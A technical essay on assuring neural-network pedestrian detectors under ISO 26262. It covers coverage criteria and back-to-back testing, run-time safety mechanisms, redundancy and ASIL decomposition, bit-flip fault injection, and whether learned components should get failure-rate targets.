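The input interface needs more attention than in ordinary code because a network accepts any image of the right size. If a camera driver delivers the colours in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue, the software does not crash, but the detector may find fewer pedestrians. A useful interface test therefore sends a few stored images with known results through the same path as the camera's images.

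Resource usage evaluation also applies to neural networks. SMIRK must process at least 10 images per second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. In the system tests, the median was 22.0 milliseconds and the longest time was 51.6. The researchers measured these times on a computer running the simulator, with the software written in Python, so a carmaker would have to repeat the measurement on the control unit. Measuring the worst case also requires a suitable test image. The network does the same work for every image, but YOLO then removes duplicate boxes, which probably takes longer when there are more boxes. A crowded street would be a suitable test, but SMIRK's operating conditions allow only one pedestrian.

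### What a back-to-back test means for a network

A back-to-back test compares a drawn model with the code generated from it. Engineers specify the behavior they want in the model, so agreement between the two is evidence that the code is correct. Salay and Czarnecki presumably reject the test for machine learning because a learned component has no such model.

But the network does exist in two versions, the trained one and the one converted for the vehicle's processor. Running both on the same images measures what the conversion changed. It does not show that either version is right, because if the trained network fails to detect a child, a faithful conversion will fail in the same way and still pass the test.

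The test also needs a tolerance, because rounding makes small differences unavoidable. SMIRK's detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence is at least 0.448. Suppose the converted network's confidence never differs from the original's by more than 0.01 on the test images. Decisions can then differ only for objects that the original scores between 0.438 and 0.458. The team can count these objects, check which are real pedestrians, and limit the number of new misses in each slice. A limit on the average difference would be weaker, since the same average could come from harmless changes on empty roads or from a few missed pedestrians.

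Comparing separately trained networks also resembles a back-to-back test. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, alters images until at least one of several similar networks gives a different answer from the others. A disagreement means at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the image first, but the method misses faults that all the networks share.

### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

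The 2011 edition gives two reasons for measuring coverage: to check whether the test cases are complete and to show that the unit contains no unintended functionality. If coverage is too low, the developer adds tests or gives a rationale.

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. A single input achieves 100% coverage of the two-unit network's C function, because every call runs every statement.

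Branch coverage also requires each decision to come out both ways. It tells a tester more if the code has a separate branch for each ReLU:

```c
h1 = x1 + x2;
if (h1 < 0.0F) { h1 = 0.0F; }
h2 = x1 - x2;
if (h2 < 0.0F) { h2 = 0.0F; }
y = h1 - h2;
```

For inputs between 0 and 1, h1 is never negative, so no test can reach the first branch. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover everything else, because h2 before the ReLU is 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1). In the original version with a loop, (0, 1) alone is enough because both units share one line of code.

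MC/DC matters when one decision combines several conditions. Suppose a car brakes if (A or B) and C, where A means that the camera reports a pedestrian, B that the laser scanner does, and C that a collision is near. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give four tests that achieve full MC/DC for a decision of this form:

| Test | A | B | C | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
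| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in A and have different results, so A alone can change the decision. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. Each decision in the two-unit code has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond branch coverage there.

A network can pass tests that achieve full coverage and still be badly wrong. Suppose training had set the weight from x2 to h2 to −0.5 instead of −1. At (1, 0), h2 is 1 and the output is 0. At (0, 1), h2 is 0 and the output is 1. Both outputs are correct, so the two tests pass, and they still cover every reachable branch. But the output is wrong wherever x1 is more than half of x2 and x2 is not zero, a region that makes up three quarters of the input square. At (1, 1), for example, the network gives 1.5 instead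 of 2.

The boundary-value method in Table 8 would have found this fault, because a tester who applies it to two inputs between 0 and 1 tries all four corners of the input square, including (1, 1).

Coverage reveals behaviour in ordinary code that no test has reached, though it does not prove that code correct either. If a programmer had written a rule to ignore construction workers and no test included one, the coverage report would show an unexecuted branch. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejects some images of construction workers, but no branch in its code corresponds to this behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki note that branch coverage and MC/DC do apply to decision trees, because each branch of a tree is a learned rule.

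Developers should still measure statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the inference code. These metrics show, for example, whether any test has triggered the check for invalid sensor values.

### Neuron coverage

DeepXplore's researchers introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as an adaptation of statement coverage, with a network's internal units, or neurons, in the place of statements:

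neuron coverage = units whose output exceeds t for at least one test / all units

Here t is a threshold that the tester chooses, and the outputs in each layer are first scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The coverage depends heavily on t. In a six-unit example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same test gives 67% coverage with t = 0 and 17% with t = 0.75.

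In the two-unit network, the input (1, 0) sets both units to 1. If any positive output counts as active, this test alone gives 100% neuron coverage, including for the version with the wrong weight. Sun and colleagues observe that a few training inputs can also be enough for 100% coverage in larger networks.

Researchers have proposed stricter coverage measures. One divides each unit's output range into sections and requires a test that produces an output in each section. Another, surprise coverage, measures how far the unit outputs for a test are from those for the training data, divides the range of distances into intervals, and requires tests in each interval.

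### MC/DC for networks

Sun and colleagues transferred the idea of MC/DC to pairs of units in neighbouring layers. The unit in the later layer is the decision, and the units that feed it are the conditions. In sign-sign coverage, the strictest of their four variants, two inputs cover a pair if:

- the condition unit switches between active and inactive,
- no other unit in its layer switches, and
- the decision unit switches too.

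Their small example network has two neighbouring layers of three units each. When the input changes from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), the weighted sum of the first unit in the earlier layer falls from 0.4 to −1, while the other two units in that layer do not switch. The sum of the first unit in the later layer falls from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs cover this pair of units. The other three variants accept a sufficiently large change in value instead of a switch, for the condition, the decision or both.

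If the output y of the two-unit network is the decision, sign-sign coverage is impossible, because y is never negative. Between (1, 0) and (0, 1), h2 switches, h1 does not, and y rises from 0 to 1. This pair of tests therefore satisfies the variant that counts a change in the decision's value. The network with the wrong weight passes both tests.

The number of pairs grows quickly with network size. NVIDIA's steering network has about 121,000 in its fully connected layers alone. Testing most of these pairs requires two images between which exactly one of 1,152 units switches on or off. Recorded driving will rarely contain such images, so Sun and colleagues generate them by solving equations or following the network's gradients. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reduces the number of pairs by grouping units into feature maps, and suggests that such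 criteria could become part of certification. That would require evidence that the criteria find faults.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Most early support for structural coverage criteria came from experiments with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues treated adversarial examples as a proxy for faults and found that tests generated to meet their criteria exposed undesired behaviour.

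*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questions that interpretation. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were almost everywhere in the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images were very sparse. A method that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them whether or not it measures coverage, and the paper attributes the earlier successes to the search.

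Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They added a term to two standard attack methods that rewards activating more units, and so controlled how much coverage the generated tests reached. They generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks, including two steering networks based on NVIDIA's design. Then they checked whether higher neuron coverage went together with three properties of a good test suite:

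| Property of the tests | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find wrong answers | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| They look like natural images | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| They produce a balanced range of answers | 3 | 21 | 64 |

Raising coverage usually made the tests less natural, and the number of faults they found fell more often than it rose. For road vehicles, the loss of naturalness is probably the most serious result, because a wrong answer to an image that no camera would produce is weak evidence of how the network will behave in traffic.

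The negative result is partly due to the experiment's design. The attack and the coverage term pull each image in different directions, so giving coverage more weight makes the attack less effective. The results are therefore weak evidence about recorded images that happen to reach higher coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues accordingly warn against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, but do not call it useless. They also cite research that found no strong link between code coverage and fault detection in ordinary software, so part of the problem is not specific to neural networks.

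According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven tool for their 2020 paper, *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. Coverage went up, but the quality of the networks did not improve accordingly. The tool was also less effective than a standard attack that ignores coverage.

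The newest measures also have problems. Neural coverage (NLC), published in 2023, uses the spread of the units' outputs and the correlations between them, so it needs no threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that it can fall when a team adds tests. If two tests give a unit the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes the original tests. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but its value then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when it has tested enough.

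Kim and colleagues also used faults closer to developers' mistakes. They took 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image classifier, such as ones trained with badly chosen settings, and counted how many they could distinguish from the original using each of two test sets. The ordinary test images exposed 44. Slightly disturbed images, on which the original network's answers had not changed, exposed 46. NLC's developers had assumed that such disturbed images were the weaker test set. A difference of two is too small to show that they are stronger, but it undermines that assumption. Kim and colleagues add that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in networks. Until one exists, the link between any coverage measure for networks and real faults remains unproven.

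### Covering the input domain instead

Salay and Czarnecki handle input coverage through their data set requirements. They also keep structural coverage for networks and suggest the neuron measures for it. They require any tests added to raise coverage to meet the data set requirements too, which would exclude most images that a search program generates.

Coverage of the input domain is better than structural coverage for judging whether the test cases are complete. If the tests lack a pair of classes, such as a child walking towards the car, the team knows what to photograph, but it doesn't know what to photograph to activate an internal unit that has never been active. Classes of pedestrians, distances and weather also keep their meaning when the team retrains the network, and internal units may not. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*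 that measures tied to the network's structure can take a lot of work because developers retrain so often. They still expect more assurance from using both kinds of measure than from one alone.

Input-domain coverage is weaker for the other purpose, showing that there is no unintended functionality, because a list of classes contains only what someone put on it. SMIRK's verification exposed a weakness in the handling of construction workers because the simulator's catalogue happened to include one and the researchers had kept that figure out of training. If the verification data had contained only office workers, the weakness would have stayed hidden, even with every listed pair covered.

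In 2023, Kim and colleagues described a method that reduces this dependence on a list. A separate network learns to summarize each input as a few features, and the tester measures how many combinations of these features the tests contain. This coverage correlated strongly with fault detection. Testers don't have to name the features in advance, but the network learns them from a data set, so they may not represent something absent from the data. The features also may not correspond to anything a person would recognize, and then a missing combination is as hard to turn into a test as an inactive unit.

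Clause 9 allows developers to combine these measures. A developer can report full branch coverage for the inference code and state in the rationale that this coverage provides no evidence about the weights. For the weights, the rationale would list the classes and the covered pairs, with a separate pass limit for each slice. SMIRK would have failed a 7% limit on misses at the edge of the image, and its developers would have had to improve the detector or justify the exception.

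## Run-time checks, redundancy and fault injection around a network

Testing before release leaves some faults in a network. SMIRK's detector, for example, missed 16% of the pedestrians at the edge of the image. ISO 26262 therefore also provides for safety mechanisms that detect errors while the car is driving and limit their effects. These mechanisms are outside the network, so engineers can write most of them as ordinary programs. How much they help depends on whether they can detect the network's wrong outputs.

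### From two tables to two notes

The 2011 edition of Part 6 had one table of six mechanisms for detecting errors and another of four for handling them. Salay and Czarnecki reprint the marks for handling:

| Error handling, 2011 edition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a computation | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
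| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

The 2018 edition has neither table. Clause 7.4.12 requires mechanisms for detecting and handling errors "depending on the results" of the safety analyses, but it lists possible mechanisms only in notes, which are guidance rather than requirements (ISO 2011). The notes keep the old mechanisms in some form and add others, such as timing checks and switching a function off to reach a safe state. They also distinguish homogeneous redundancy, which runs similar software more than once mainly to control hardware faults, from diverse redundancy, which uses dissimilar software mainly to control systematic faults.

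An ASIL D team can therefore no longer look up a mark for parallel redundancy and has to decide which mechanisms it needs from its own safety analysis. If the analysis of a pedestrian detector lists crashes and memory faults but not missed pedestrians, it will not lead to any mechanism against missed pedestrians.

### The Waterloo verdicts

Salay and Czarnecki generally favour the ten mechanisms of 2011 but have reservations about some. The last column of the table applies each mechanism to a pedestrian detector.

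| Mechanism | Waterloo verdict | Effect on a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Unaffected | Catches broken sensor values, but a wrong confidence still lies between 0 and 1 |
| Plausibility check | Limited to the partial specification | Rejects a "pedestrian" 3 metres tall |
| Detection of data errors | Limited to the partial specification | Finds changed weights |
| External monitor | Limited to the partial specification | Notices that the detector has stopped or is late |
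| Control flow monitoring | Unaffected | Notices skipped steps, but a wrong answer takes the same steps as a right one |
| Diverse design | Applicable, with different model types or training data | Helps only where the versions fail on different images |
| Static recovery | Applicable in the software that runs the network | Reloads damaged weights, but repeating a sound computation repeats its mistake |
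| Graceful degradation | Applicable | Slows the car, once something has noticed a problem |
| Parallel redundancy | Applicable, relies on diversity | Same limit as diverse design |
| Correcting codes | Applicable | Repair flipped bits in the weights |

The verdicts on error detecting codes and watchdogs look too strict, because neither method needs even a partial specification of a pedestrian. An error detecting code checks stored weights against a number computed earlier, and a watchdog checks whether an answer arrives on time. The restriction makes sense only for monitors that evaluate the content of the network's output.

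The verdict on diversity is too favourable without figures on shared errors. Apart from diversity, only the plausibility check and similar monitors can reject an output that the network computed correctly from uncorrupted weights, and they mostly remove false alarms.

### A programmed fallback under 8 feet

Salay and Czarnecki adapt the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verifiable component takes over from a complex one. The network classifies each object, but if its confidence is low, a programmed rule classifies any object less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall as a pedestrian. The partial specification gives this height limit as a necessary condition for being a pedestrian, so the rule is conservative.

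In their example the network has already reported a pedestrian, with low confidence. There the rule can only confirm the report or withdraw it for a tall object. The design prevents misses only if the rule also runs when the network doubtfully answers "no". Suppose it runs whenever the network puts the probability of a pedestrian between 0.1 and 0.9, and a laser scanner supplies the objects and their heights:

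| In front of the car | Height | Network's probability | Rule runs | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing | 1.75 m | 0.97 | No | Pedestrian |
| Child half hidden by a hedge | 1.10 m | 0.35 | Yes | Pedestrian, which the network alone would have missed |
| Litter bin | 1.00 m | 0.30 | Yes | Pedestrian, a false alarm |
| Delivery van | 2.60 m | 0.40 | Yes | No pedestrian |
| Man with a child on his shoulders | 2.50 m | 0.40 | Yes | No pedestrian, a miss |
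| Adult in a dark coat beside a post | 1.75 m | 0.04 | No | No pedestrian, a miss |
| Person whom the scanner merges with a parked van | none | none | No | Nothing to classify, a miss |

Confident mistakes and people who are never detected as objects are much more serious than errors in the height measurement, because an adult of 1.75 metres would have to appear 39% too tall to escape the rule. If the network both finds and classifies the objects, as YOLO does, everyone it overlooks belongs in the last row, so the design needs a separate source of objects.

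Suppose, using invented figures, that a car passes 1,000 pedestrians and the network fails to report 40 of them. The scanner never reported 5 of these as objects, the network misclassified 20 with high confidence, and it was uncertain about 15. The rule recovers those 15, leaving 25 missed. On the same roads the car passes 100,000 other objects, and the network is uncertain about 1% of them. Nine tenths of those are under 8 feet, as most cars are, so the rule wrongly treats 900 objects as pedestrians. If one in 50 of these is where the car would have to brake, the car brakes needlessly 18 times to recover 15 pedestrians.

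Whether that is acceptable depends on how the car responds. Needless full braking on a motorway was the ASIL D event in the first section. Salay and Czarnecki use the classification for a milder response, in which the planner assumes that a possible pedestrian may move unpredictably and makes the car drive more cautiously.

The trigger for the fallback may also be unreliable. Salay and Czarnecki note that distance from the classifier's decision boundary, a common measure of confidence, becomes less reliable for rarer inputs, which are the inputs for which the car most needs the fallback. They suggest using Bayesian learning to get better measures.

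Salay and Czarnecki's "safety envelope" removes the trigger. A programmed component detects all obstacles and provides the safety function by itself, while the network only improves the driving within the limits that component sets. The component would also catch the 20 confident misses, but if it braked for every object under 8 feet in the car's way, it would make 1,800 needless stops on the invented figures. Salay and Czarnecki aim for a zero error rate with this pattern, which is possible at most for what the sensors register and the program can interpret.

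### Splitting an ASIL between channels

Two channels for the same safety requirement may allow decomposition under Part 9 of ISO 26262. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, the two levels always add up to the original. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so a B requirement decomposed from D is written B(D).

Each of the two requirements must achieve the safety goal on its own, and the team must allocate them to sufficiently independent elements. Otherwise both keep the initial ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. Independence means that a failure in one element cannot spread to the other and that no single cause can make both fail. Clause 7.4.11 of Part 6 therefore requires an analysis of dependent failures.

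The 8-foot fallback does not qualify, because the network's confidence decides whether the rule runs, so one confident mistake makes both the network and the rule fail. The safety envelope could qualify as D(D) for the programmed component and QM(D) for the network. The network would then need no ASIL, but the programmed component would have to meet the whole requirement at ASIL D, including for the person beside the van.

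Using two networks, each at B(D), raises further difficulties because they may share a camera, a processor, a software library or a set of labels. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes cars that run ASIL D braking and ASIL B perception on the same hardware, which requires strict separation in time and memory. This separation stops one program from disturbing another, but it does not protect against two networks having learned the same mistake.

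Redundancy also depends on how the car combines the channels. If either network can trigger the brakes, both must fail before the car misses a pedestrian, but one false alarm is enough to stop the car. The channels are then not redundant for the goal "do not brake without reason", so neither can take a lower ASIL for that goal. If both networks must agree, the channels are redundant against false alarms but not against missed pedestrians. A single pair of channels therefore can't support decomposition for both goals.

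*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped develop the standard, reports that even for ordinary systems, companies do not always apply decomposition as intended. It also points out that decomposition concerns systematic failures and does not lower the ASIL for random hardware failures.

### How often separately trained networks fail together

*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) credits John Knight and Nancy Leveson with the first large experiment, in 1986, on whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the failures were strongly correlated and that a few kinds of fault caused most of the coincident failures. It also cites gaps and ambiguities in the specification as a source of shared faults. Later work found that several versions can still improve reliability without being independent. For networks,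 the labelling instructions probably serve as the specification. If they don't mention people on scooters, two networks trained on entirely different photographs may both learn to ignore those people.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the effect on image classifiers. They trained pairs of small networks and varied whether the two shared their training data, their architecture and the method of setting their starting weights. They then calculated the correlation ρ between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail together. If each network fails with probability p, then:

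probability that both fail = ρ × p × (1 − p) + p²

If two networks each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is only p². The last two columns below are calculated from the published correlations and average accuracies, assuming that both networks in a pair fail equally often.

| Pair of networks | ρ | Error rate of one | Both fail if independent | Both fail at the measured ρ |
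|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters, everything shared | 0.71 | 8.8% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten letters, nothing shared | 0.58 | 10.4% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Small photographs, everything shared | 0.73 | 27.7% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Small photographs, nothing shared | 0.65 | 33.7% | 11.4% | 25.9% |

Using different architectures and starting weights made almost no difference to the correlation. Training on different data lowered it, but the resulting networks were also less accurate. The calculation suggests that the pairs with nothing in common were no better as a safety measure than the matched pairs, and were worse for photographs.

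Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain eighth of the images, but was 0.99 or 1.0 in the least uncertain eighth. The networks probably made few errors on these confident images, and some of those may be wrong labels rather than wrong answers, so the correlation near 1 may overstate the problem. Still, a monitor that triggers when two networks disagree would miss such errors, as would a fallback that triggers when uncertainty is high.

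They then added a training term that penalised shared mistakes. It could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing the networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions, to stand in for different sensors, worked better but did not make their errors independent either. All the tasks were small academic ones, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, radar and laser scanners, which differ physically. A radar and a camera may well share fewer errors than two cameras, but a team would have to show that for its own system.

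Showing independence by testing can take millions of labelled cases. Suppose the two channels may fail together in at most one case per million. If they are independent, each could fail in one case per thousand, which takes only thousands of tests to confirm. With a failure correlation of ρ = 0.58, they would fail together about 580 times per million, and even with ρ = 0.01 about 11 times. The team would have to show that the correlation is about 0.001 or less, which by the paper's formula takes 3 to 14 million labelled cases, depending on the confidence required. Testing the complete system directly would take about as many. An argument for independence therefore has to rest largely on how the channels work, such as the physics of their sensors. The measured correlation serves as a check that can refute the argument.

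### The redundant transformer proposal

Kirchner and colleagues propose a separate encoder for each sensor, as described under modularity, which builds redundancy into a single transformer. A transformer is a type of network that weighs all parts of its input against each other. Separate decoders produce obstacles, maps or driving commands from the encoders' shared values. The system can tolerate the loss of a sensor only if the remaining sensors provide enough information. Kirchner and colleagues compare the fusion of the internal values to voting between redundant hardware channels.

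The comparison with voting is the weakest part of the proposal. A voter receives complete answers from separate channels, so it can detect that they differ and discard one. The transformer mixes partial results and produces a single answer. If a misaligned laser scanner reports a clear road with full confidence, nothing in the design guarantees that the camera's data will override it, and the output does not show that the sensors disagreed. The proposal mainly addresses missing sensors, which are easier to handle than sensors that give wrong data.

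The design does not meet the conditions for decomposition either, because neither encoder achieves the safety goal alone. Both depend on the same fusion stage and decoders and, in the implementation, the same image network. According to Gottschalk and colleagues, a single network that fuses all sensors can only be tested as a whole.

The proposal may still improve availability, and a team could test that by blanking one sensor at a time and measuring the detection rate. To justify a lower ASIL, the team would need two complete paths, each producing its own list of obstacles, and an ordinary program outside both paths to compare the lists. This design loses some of the accuracy that early fusion can bring.

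### Fault injection into the weights

A fault injection test introduces a fault to see whether the system tolerates it. Radlak and colleagues observe that ISO 26262 does not define the test in detail, which allows for machine learning equivalents.

The random changes to weights that the Waterloo researchers suggest are a poor way of finding the dangerous cases, because the effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. A weight of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit floating-point format can change as follows:

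| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In a 32-bit floating-point number, 23 bits belong to the fraction, so most random flips have little effect. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites simulations in which flips in high exponent bits caused disproportionately large errors, and others in which one flip in a most significant bit reduced a network's accuracy to near chance.

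Testing every bit is also slow. SMIRK's detector has 7.5 million weights of 32 bits each, or 240 million bits in total. At 22 milliseconds per image, testing every single-bit flip on one image would take 61 days. Andreasyan and colleagues propose a learning program that chooses the next fault based on the results of earlier ones, though they have not tested the idea.

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) runs a targeted search for harmful bit flips in driver-assistance networks. It concentrates on pairs of flips, a realistic fault in memory chips. SMIRK's detector would have about 3 × 10¹⁶ such pairs. The method uses the network's gradients to estimate which weight bits matter most, then checks these candidates against a measure of the network's behaviour. It then uses safety rules to choose the moment in a drive when the fault would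 do most harm. The resulting hazards include unintended acceleration, lane departure and collisions. Because the weights stay in memory, one brief disturbance affects every later image until something restores them.

The experiment uses double flips because SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), the usual error-correcting code for memory, detects and reports them but cannot correct them. A car can handle this fault by reloading its weights after such a report or by handing over to a fallback, so the injection test should run with these mechanisms switched on. A program could also recheck the weights itself. SMIRK's weights occupy 30 megabytes, which a processor reading 10 gigabytes per second can read in 3 milliseconds.

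A targeted search shows that dangerous faults exist, but not how often they will occur, because it picks the worst bits and moments. Checking a design against the targets for random hardware failures requires that frequency, which has to come from data on the memory and the processor.

Fault injection into weights also does not reveal wrong learned behaviour, because the tester compares the damaged network with the undamaged one. If the undamaged detector misses construction workers, a damaged copy that misses them too will pass the test.

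Injecting faults at the detector's output is more informative about the rest of the car. A tester can delete a pedestrian from the detector's reports for one second and observe whether the radar, the fallback or the planner still prevents the collision. This test covers learned errors as well as hardware faults, because the cause of the miss doesn't matter. The team still has to find out how often the network produces such a miss.

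## Counting failures: should a network be assured like software or like hardware?

How often a network misses a pedestrian is a failure rate, and ISO 26262 uses failure rates only for hardware. Hardware parts wear out or break at unpredictable times, so engineers describe these random failures with probabilities. Part 5 of the standard sets targets for how often such failures may violate a safety goal. The target is less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour at ASIL D and less than 10⁻⁷ at ASIL C, and the ASIL C value is also recommended at ASIL B. Engineers estimate the rate from the known failure rates of each type of part and the share of failures that safety mechanisms catch. According to a note in Part 5, the target values have no absolute significance and are mainly useful for comparing a new design with existing ones.

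Systematic failures follow from a mistake in the design. All software failures are systematic, while hardware can also fail randomly. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the same division in IEC 61508, which sets numerical targets only for random hardware faults. For software, developers instead apply stricter methods as the risk rises. Under what Salay and Czarnecki call the safety assurance principle, enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, so developers don't have to measure the error rate.

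### What a failed test means

A trained network resembles software in that its weights do not change after release. If it misses a pedestrian in one image, it misses that pedestrian every time it receives the same image. A bit flip in the stored weights is a random hardware failure and already belongs in the Part 5 calculation. But developers expect a network to get some test cases wrong, which they would not accept from a brake controller.

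Salay and Czarnecki conclude from the unit-testing requirements that every failure on the test set is serious at every ASIL and needs careful assessment. They argue that a very low but non-zero error rate would be acceptable for a hardware part because nobody can eliminate random failures, whereas software errors on known inputs can all be eliminated.

For a network, that last claim is true only in an unhelpful sense. SMIRK's developers could train its detector on the images it failed, such as those with pedestrians at the edge, until it finds everyone in them. But they could then no longer use those images as a test, and retraining might cause new misses on other images. Fixing a line of code removes the fault for all the inputs it affected, whereas training on a failed image doesn't guarantee that the network will handle similar images correctly.

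The Waterloo report does not follow the strict rule consistently. It also says that the maximum acceptable error rate for a learned component depends on the component's safety requirements and ASIL, and that architectural measures must handle any errors above that rate. It gives no rate for any ASIL.

### The case for a failure rate

A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still fail at times that look random, because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, give conditions under which such failures follow a Poisson process, the standard model for random events with a constant average rate:

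- The surroundings trigger the software's faults at random.
- Each fault is rarely triggered, and different faults are triggered independently.
- The conditions of use do not change over time.
- After a failure, the system restarts and carries on.

One example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. The fault had been there from the start, but the accidents seemed to happen by chance.

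The same two engineers, who work at TÜV Rheinland and Siemens, later applied this thinking to machine learning. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose charging a learned component's errors to the budget that IEC 61508 allows for dangerous random failures. They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number, which follows a bell curve for each group. Suppose that calling a left object "right" is dangerous. At the lowest safety integrity level of IEC 61508, SIL 1, the function may fail in at most one of ten demands. Half of that budget goes to the hardware and half to the classifier:

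0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here α is the probability of the dangerous mistake. The mean and the spread are both estimated from the sample, and each has its own γ, the chance that the estimate is off by more than its margin. If the developers knew the curve for left objects exactly, they would put the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above its mean. With estimates from 100 samples, the margins raise it to about 2.56.

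The calculation works because Braband and Schäbe assume the shape of the curve. SIL 4 allows only one failure in 10,000 demands, so the threshold would lie in a part of the curve where probably none of the 100 samples would fall. They call the example academic and leave open the harder problem of making a safety argument for a classifier of points in a plane when nobody knows the distribution. That problem has two dimensions, whereas a camera image has hundreds of thousands or more. To avoid an extensive assessment, they advise using the network where it cannot do harm, or having a simple conventional system check all its dangerous decisions.

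*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives a more practical reason to count failures. Some systematic faults always survive development and add to the real failure rate, whether or not a standard requires them to be counted. Learned components are likely to retain such faults, and good techniques exist for estimating how often they will become active. Leaving them out would therefore ignore what is probably the largest contribution to the failure rate.

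### The case against

Other researchers would assure the network as software. Radlak and colleagues treat a learned component as a software module and apply Part 5 only if the network runs on custom hardware. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* sketches tables of safety measures for AI, chosen by integrity level, which should be as effective as the traditional measures are for programs at the same level. That equivalence seems hard to establish without measuring error rates.

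There are better reasons to doubt the comparison with hardware. A manufacturer that puts the same type of resistor in 10,000 cars has 10,000 specimens that break at different times, but it has only one specimen of a network that all those cars run. If one car overlooks a child in an unusual costume, every car that sees the same image would too. Replacing a broken resistor repairs the car, whereas restarting a network leaves its faults in place. A car that brakes for a strange reflection at a bus shelter may do so every morning on its owner's way to work, which violates the assumption that faults are triggered rarely and independently.

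The failure rate also depends on where people drive. Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 hours in clear weather and once in 100 hours in snow. A car that spends 1% of its hours in snow then has about 2 failures per 10,000 hours, and a car that spends 10% there has about 11. Electronic parts have a similar problem, since their failure rates depend on temperature, and engineers allow for that with a profile of the expected conditions. But engineers know that temperature matters, whereas a network may be sensitive to something nobody has thought to record.

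The third difficulty is retraining, which can change a network's structure. As Salay and colleagues note, this makes it hard to reuse parts of earlier safety assessments. Schäbe and Braband reach the same conclusion for ordinary software using statistics. After a bug fix, the component usually counts as a different one, so its operating record starts again.

A low average failure rate can also hide a repairable fault. SMIRK met its limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres even though its anomaly detector rejected many images of the construction worker. A team that only compared the rate with the limit would have accepted this result.

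### How much testing a rate requires

If a system fails λ times per hour on average, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so T hours of testing without a failure shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. Similarly, n independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability per trial is below about 3/n.

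| | ASIL B and C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Target per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Failure-free hours needed | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 100 test cars, each driving 2,000 hours a year | 150 years | 1,500 years |
| One million customers' cars, each driving 300 hours a year | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| Limit per frame at 30 frames a second, if every error counted | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

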